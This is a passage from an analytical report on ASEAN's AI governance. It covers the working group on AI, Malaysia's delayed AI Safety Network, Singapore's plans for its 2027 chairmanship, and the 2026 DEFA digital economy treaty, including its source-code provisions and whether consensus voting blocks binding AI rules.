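| Expanded guide on generative AI | January 2025 | WG-AI | Digital ministers |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | January 2025 | The US contractor DAI, for the US aid agency | Digital ministers |
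| Declaration on the AI Safety Network | October 2025 | Malaysia's Ministry of Digital | National leaders |

The science ministers adopted ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024) three months after ADGSOM created WG-AI. In it, they praised the 2024 guide and noted the new group, whose tasks they understood to include generative AI. They also welcomed their own AI programme for 2024 and 2025, mainly for training, and noted a separate discussion paper on generative AI. That paper identified gaps in policy and law and recommended ways to fill them, and WG-AI's expanded guide has much the same purpose.

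The wider mandate of January 2025 looks like an attempt to bring such work together, but the digital ministers can tell only their own officials to coordinate AI policy. They cannot give orders to the science ministers, who have equal standing in the economic pillar. The division between the two groups can also seem artificial at the national level, since Viet Nam sends its minister of science and technology to the digital ministers' meeting.

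The Responsible AI Roadmap came from outside ASEAN's bodies. According to its disclaimer, DAI produced it at the request of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), under a project called Digital Frontiers. The roadmap builds on a 2023 research brief by Access Partnership, a technology-policy consultancy, and also credits the firm for its main tables. The digital ministers endorsed the roadmap at the January 2025 meeting that also widened WG-AI's mandate.

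The roadmap separates joint regional work from national work and groups the national actions by a country's readiness. "Emerging" countries should write an AI strategy and name an agency to run it. "Promising" ones should set up a national AI sandbox, and "advanced" ones should keep their governance frameworks up to date and protect at-risk groups. This is more useful to a ministry in Vientiane than seven general principles because it gives officials somewhere to start. The roadmap also attributes overlapping and even contradictory AI initiatives in the region to poor coordination and unclear mandates.

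The US government closed USAID in mid-2025, so the roadmap lost its original sponsor in the first of its six years. Carrying out the roadmap is now one of the members' tasks under ADM 2030.

### Malaysia's AI Safety Network

Malaysia made the AI Safety Network one of its economic priorities as ASEAN chair in 2025. The digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok that January. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then used a technology centre at the government-owned company MyDIGITAL to run a feasibility study and consult the other members, according to Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem*. The national leaders adopted the declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which had the advantage of chairing the summit, had taken the project from ministerial approval to adoption by the leaders in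 nine months.

The network is supposed to support ADGSOM and WG-AI, not replace them. Its planned tasks are training, safety research and partnerships with outside bodies. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* also lists guiding policy development, which is close to what WG-AI already does. In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council said the plan was for a secretariat in Malaysia to run operations and a governing council of ASEAN senior officials to set the direction.

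It would be sensible for WG-AI to write the guidance and for the network to supply the research and testing behind it. A permanent secretariat could do work that is difficult for a committee that meets a few times a year. But Singapore chairs one body and Malaysia hosts the other, so each government has a reason to want its own to be more important. In Hanoi the ministers asked only for "alignment and complementarity" between the two.

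Opening the ASEAN AI Safety Network has taken longer than agreeing to it. In August 2025, Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, looked forward to its formal establishment "by early 2026". Two days after the leaders' decision, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave a similar date for the Kuala Lumpur headquarters, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). The digital ministers also endorsed the declaration in January 2026, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported. Their joint statement called the network "newly established" in a passage on the World Bank, but at the same round of meetings the Secretary-General said it "will be established this year", according to ASEAN.

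The date then slipped further. In May, Kao expected the network "late this year" (Kao, 2026, *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*). On 18 July, Kao promised only that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). Kao gave no reason for the delay in either speech. The July promise seems to be the latest official statement, so it is uncertain whether the network was operating by early December 2026.

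In the May speech in Beijing, Kao also proposed a new role for the network. It could cooperate on regulatory sandboxes to test whether AI models comply with the rules, and help develop a governance framework reflecting "shared consensus between ASEAN and China". Kao urged ASEAN to move beyond governance principles and concentrate on deploying AI at scale.

### Singapore's plans for 2027

Deployment was also the main theme of the Philippines' year as ASEAN chair. ASEAN (2026) reported that leaders at the May 2026 summit welcomed a Philippine proposal for an AI hub that would give small businesses tools, training and shared computing power. They also looked forward to an ASEAN AI summit in September. The Philippines planned a leaders' declaration in November on AI and the growth of small firms.

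Singapore intends to continue this work when it takes the chair. "We will bring more SMEs, workers, and governments together to use AI better," its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a conference in Jakarta in June (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Teo promised more investment in shared regional resources, including language models, governance toolkits and training. Singapore has already developed one such resource, SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asian languages, which users have downloaded more than 200,000 times.

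Teo also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", in which each country tries to own everything from the chips to the applications. Teo argued that most countries could not do that and should concentrate on governing AI well and keeping a choice of suppliers. The argument suits Singapore, which has more AI services to offer its neighbours than most members, but it is also realistic for poorer members.

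On governance, Teo said Singapore would make it easier for data to cross borders and would work to align the members' approaches to AI. Singapore will be well placed to try, because it will chair the leaders' summits in the same year that IMDA, if it keeps its present role, chairs WG-AI.

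## The 2026 digital economy treaty and the limits of consensus

The easier data flows that Teo promised for 2027 will depend partly on DEFA, the binding digital economy treaty that all eleven members signed in November 2026. DEFA covers AI, but trade and economic officials negotiated it, not ADGMIN. These officials were used to writing treaties and worked through their own chain of committees. Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that DEFA replaces ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

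### Nearly three years of negotiation

ASEAN's leaders committed to negotiating the treaty in 2021, as part of their plan for recovering from the pandemic. The Economic Community Council launched the talks in Jakarta in September 2023 and endorsed a short framework to guide them. Under this framework, a committee on e-commerce and the digital economy ran the negotiations and reported to the senior economic officials, the economic ministers and the Council. The committee had to coordinate with "relevant ASEAN sectoral bodies", which presumably included ADGSOM, but the digital ministers were not in the reporting line.

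The framework listed nine areas for negotiation, most of them familiar trade subjects such as electronic documents, payments and competition. AI was the example given under the eighth, "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up "mechanisms for regulatory cooperation" so that standards and regulations could keep up with new technology. The aims for payments, by contrast, included "developing relevant regulation". So from the outset the negotiators treated AI as something for regulators to discuss with each other, and had no instruction to write common rules for it.

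| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2023 | Endorsed the framework and launched the talks | Economic Community Council, Jakarta |
| 24 October 2025 | Announced "substantial conclusion" | Economic Community Council, Kuala Lumpur |
| 7 May 2026 | Ordered officials to settle the remaining issues | Economic Community Council, Cebu |
| 27–29 May 2026 | Settled them | Senior economic officials, Manila |
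| 14 November 2026 | Signed the treaty | Ministers of the eleven members, Manila |
| About 13 May 2027 | Entry into force due | |

The October 2025 announcement came after 14 rounds of talks, according to ASEAN (2025). "Substantial conclusion" means that negotiators have agreed on most of a text but not all of it, and the rest took another seven months. Thailand chaired the negotiating committee. *Thailand Leads ASEAN to Conclude Landmark Digital Economy Agreement* (2026), from the Thai government's website Thailand.go.th, describes the country's job as steering the talks "toward consensus".

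ASEAN can get past a deadlock without a vote, as the last stage shows. The committee had not settled every issue, so the ministers told the senior economic officials to settle the rest, which they did within three weeks, ASEAN (2026) reported. ASEAN has not disclosed what each government gave up or which issues were still open in May, so it is impossible to say whether AI was one of them.

### When the treaty takes effect

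Singapore's trade ministry says the treaty will enter into force 180 days after the signing, which puts the date at 13 May 2027. Some reports give "early 2027". That phrase seems to come from Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, who wants the first joint projects ready early that year. Governments can prepare projects before a treaty is in force, so the two dates are compatible.

National ratification could delay the treaty's entry into force. Before the talks ended, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the signed text would go through "the domestic approval processes of the various ASEAN countries", and that the Philippines would have to ratify it, but still expected it to take effect in 2027. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), written in November 2025, forecast entry into force in late 2027 or 2028 and warned that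 the provisions on data flows could delay ratification in Indonesia or Viet Nam.

The effect of a late ratification depends on the clause that sets when the treaty takes effect. If the treaty can start with only the members that have finished their procedures, it can still start on 13 May, and the others will join later. If all eleven must finish first, one slow government can delay the treaty for the other ten. The e-commerce agreement that DEFA replaces is a discouraging precedent, since members signed it in January 2019 and it came into force in December 2021.

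### What the treaty may require on AI

The governments signed the treaty on 14 November but had not published its text by the next day, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Singapore's trade ministry had expected the text to be published at the signing. No public copy seems to have appeared since, although one may have come out late in November. Without the text, nobody outside the governments can judge whether the AI article creates a duty or only promises cooperation.

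The available evidence suggests that the treaty provides for cooperation on AI. The 2023 framework set no stronger goal, and ASEAN's statement on the end of the talks mentions AI only as an example of the "emerging technologies" that the treaty covers. Before the final text existed, JETRO predicted mechanisms for cooperation and for sharing good practice, without binding obligations, because most members had no AI regulation of their own.

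A legally binding treaty can contain very weak clauses. If the AI article says that members "shall endeavour to cooperate" on AI standards, a government could comply by sending one official to one workshop. If it instead requires members to recognise each other's safety tests, a company whose test results Thailand refused could ask its own government to complain.

It is also unclear whether that complaint could be taken to dispute settlement. ASEAN's standing dispute protocol applies by default, but members may have agreed otherwise for this treaty. They have done so before, excluding the entire e-commerce chapter of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement between ASEAN states and five of their neighbours, from dispute settlement.

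Another provision of the treaty, on source code, could affect AI more. Software companies do not want governments to make them hand over their code as a condition of selling in a market, and trade agreements increasingly protect them from this. JETRO lists such protection among DEFA's contents. But a regulator may have good reason to want the code. For example, if a bank's AI system rejects far more loan applications from one ethnic group than from another, inspectors might need to look inside it to find out why.

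In October 2025 civil society groups warned that DEFA could limit governments' ability to "access and audit source code and algorithms" in sectors such as finance and energy, according to FMA's *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement*. If they are right, the treaty's firmest rule on AI would restrict regulators rather than developers. But that is far from certain. ERIA's *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* found that recent trade agreements had moved from blanket bans on disclosure requirements to bans with exceptions for regulators. JETRO also expected exceptions for national security.

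*Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026) reported that the groups repeated their request for the text in September 2026 and asked for stronger safeguards for privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate. Labour groups criticised the lack of transparency again at the signing, according to Daily Tribune's *DEFA*. Governments commonly keep draft trade agreements private to protect their bargaining position, but that reason no longer applies once they have signed. Members whose parliaments must approve the treaty will need a public text anyway.

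### Flexible participation in practice

Gan said after the signing that members differ widely in infrastructure, regulation and the readiness of their businesses. The treaty therefore lets members that are ready start an initiative and lets the others join later. Gan said this allows ASEAN "to progress not at the slowest member". "ASEAN minus X" in Article 21 of the Charter is based on the same idea.

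Gan gave the example of countries that are willing to let data in a particular sector cross their borders. They could begin among themselves, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. If Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand did this for health insurance, an insurer in Kuala Lumpur could process a claim from a Thai hospital on servers in Singapore under one set of conditions. Laos would not have to change its rules, and could join once it had a data protection authority able to supervise the arrangement.

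All eleven governments still had to agree to the treaty that lets some of them go ahead first. But a government gives up much less by letting its neighbours go ahead than by accepting the same duty at the same time, so it has less reason to object. This flexibility was planned from the start, since the 2023 framework called for a "structurally flexible" agreement.

The arrangement disadvantages the members that wait. JETRO expected Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to move quickly and the less developed members to need transition periods of five to ten years. Companies that need to move data would have reason to invest in the first group. The gap in digital infrastructure between the strongest and weakest members had already widened under the last masterplan. The early members would also write the detailed conditions that latecomers have to accept.

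The same method could work for AI. For instance, three or four governments with the staff to evaluate AI systems could agree to accept each other's results, then admit other governments as those built up the skills. There is no sign yet that anyone plans this under DEFA. The priority projects Gan named were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

Even those may take a while. In *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question*, a commentary for the Jakarta think tank CSIS Indonesia, Rafitrandi and Setiawan (2026) asked whether the region was ready to deliver what the treaty promises. JETRO thought real digital integration would take a decade. It expected the rules on data flows to resemble RCEP's, under which each government decides which restrictions are necessary. It advised Japanese companies to assume that Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand would still require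 certain data to be stored domestically.

ASEAN's economic forecast for the treaty also looks too high. ASEAN cites studies estimating that the region's digital economy will reach about US$1 trillion by 2030 on current trends and US$2 trillion with DEFA. But Cepeda reported that Google, the Singaporean investment company Temasek and the consultancy Bain project US$368 billion for 2026 and more than US$1 trillion only by 2035. If the two forecasts measure roughly the same thing, the digital economy would have to grow by more than 50 per cent a year from 2026 to reach US$2 trillion by 2030, and the treaty is not yet in force.

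### Does consensus rule out binding AI rules?

People who doubt that ASEAN can regulate AI usually point first to each member's veto and the lack of penalties for members that ignore rules they have accepted. Capacity is another problem, because a duty to test AI systems before release means little in a country without people who can run the tests, and its government might reasonably refuse to sign up. Sovereignty is also an obstacle, since several members want to keep control over data and online content within their borders, and an AI rule with any force would affect both.

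Eleven governments, each with a veto, signed DEFA, a binding treaty on digital trade, so consensus evidently does not prevent binding rules. Reaching agreement took nearly three years and probably required many exceptions. Consensus gives the most reluctant government a strong influence over how demanding the rules are. Flexible participation can reduce that influence by letting that government wait to join.

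DEFA is only limited evidence, however, that ASEAN members could agree on binding AI safety rules. A trade agreement offers every member benefits fairly soon, such as customers for its exporters or cheaper payments for its migrant workers, and negotiators can exchange a concession in one chapter for a gain in another. An AI safety rule imposes costs on companies and regulators now to prevent harm that may never occur, or may occur in another country. A government that gladly signed DEFA could still refuse to make developers report accidents to a regional office.

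There is also a case for keeping the rules voluntary for now. Where national laws differ, a common guide can at least help officials use the same definitions and similar risk assessments, which makes a later agreement easier to write. DEFA developed partly this way. Under the 2023 framework, negotiators were to build on both the binding e-commerce agreement and ASEAN's Digital Integration Framework.

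The arguments so far do not distinguish between two obstacles, the voting rule and the members' own preferences. One way to separate them is to ask whether eight of ASEAN's eleven governments would vote for a regional AI law if a two-thirds majority could bind the other three.

Judging by their domestic policies, ASEAN members would probably not vote for a regional AI law. Viet Nam is the clearest supporter of legislation. Its AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. Singapore, which has the region's strongest AI sector, relies on voluntary model frameworks. Indonesia has an ethics circular, and Cambodia has only listed an AI law as a priority. JETRO observed in late 2025 that most members had no AI regulation. Some may have moved since, but drafting a domestic law does not mean a member is ready to vote for a regional one.

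Members also differ on narrower questions, such as access to source code. ERIA describes requirements in Indonesia's public procurement, access for criminal investigations in Malaysia, and safeguards under trade secret law in Thailand. These governments want to see the code for different purposes, and a majority vote would not show which purpose a common rule should serve.

In June 2026 Indonesia, ASEAN's most populous member, called for a shared framework on AI. This suggests some demand for common rules, but not necessarily binding ones, because ASEAN has used "framework" for both a treaty and sets of voluntary principles. Regional duties that governments can enforce would go further than Indonesia's own ethics circular.

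The lack of binding AI rules therefore mostly reflects the members' preferences, and the consensus rule matters less than critics suggest. There is no public record of one or two members blocking an AI rule that most supported. This is only limited evidence, because officials are unlikely to propose a rule they expect to be vetoed, and any objections would be raised in private meetings.

A majority voting rule can also affect negotiations when no one is outvoted. EU governments could have passed the bloc's AI Act by a qualified majority, but all 27 backed it in February 2024, including some that had recently had serious doubts. A government that expects to be outvoted has good reason to bargain for changes instead of refusing. Under ASEAN's consensus rule, a doubtful government can simply wait. With majority voting, the members that want AI rules might get somewhat stronger ones, but they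 would depend on the outvoted governments to carry them out, with no court or regional regulator to enforce them.

ASEAN's members are more likely to change their own laws than the Charter. Viet Nam did not need anyone's consent to legislate, and companies that sell AI systems there now have to meet its requirements. If Cambodia and others pass their own laws, businesses will face several sets of rules and may ask for a common one, much as they did with e-commerce. The 2023 framework called for DEFA to be a "dynamic agreement" that takes account of new developments. If the final text includes a review procedure, trade officials could use it to turn cooperation on AI into obligations, provided that all eleven governments agreed.
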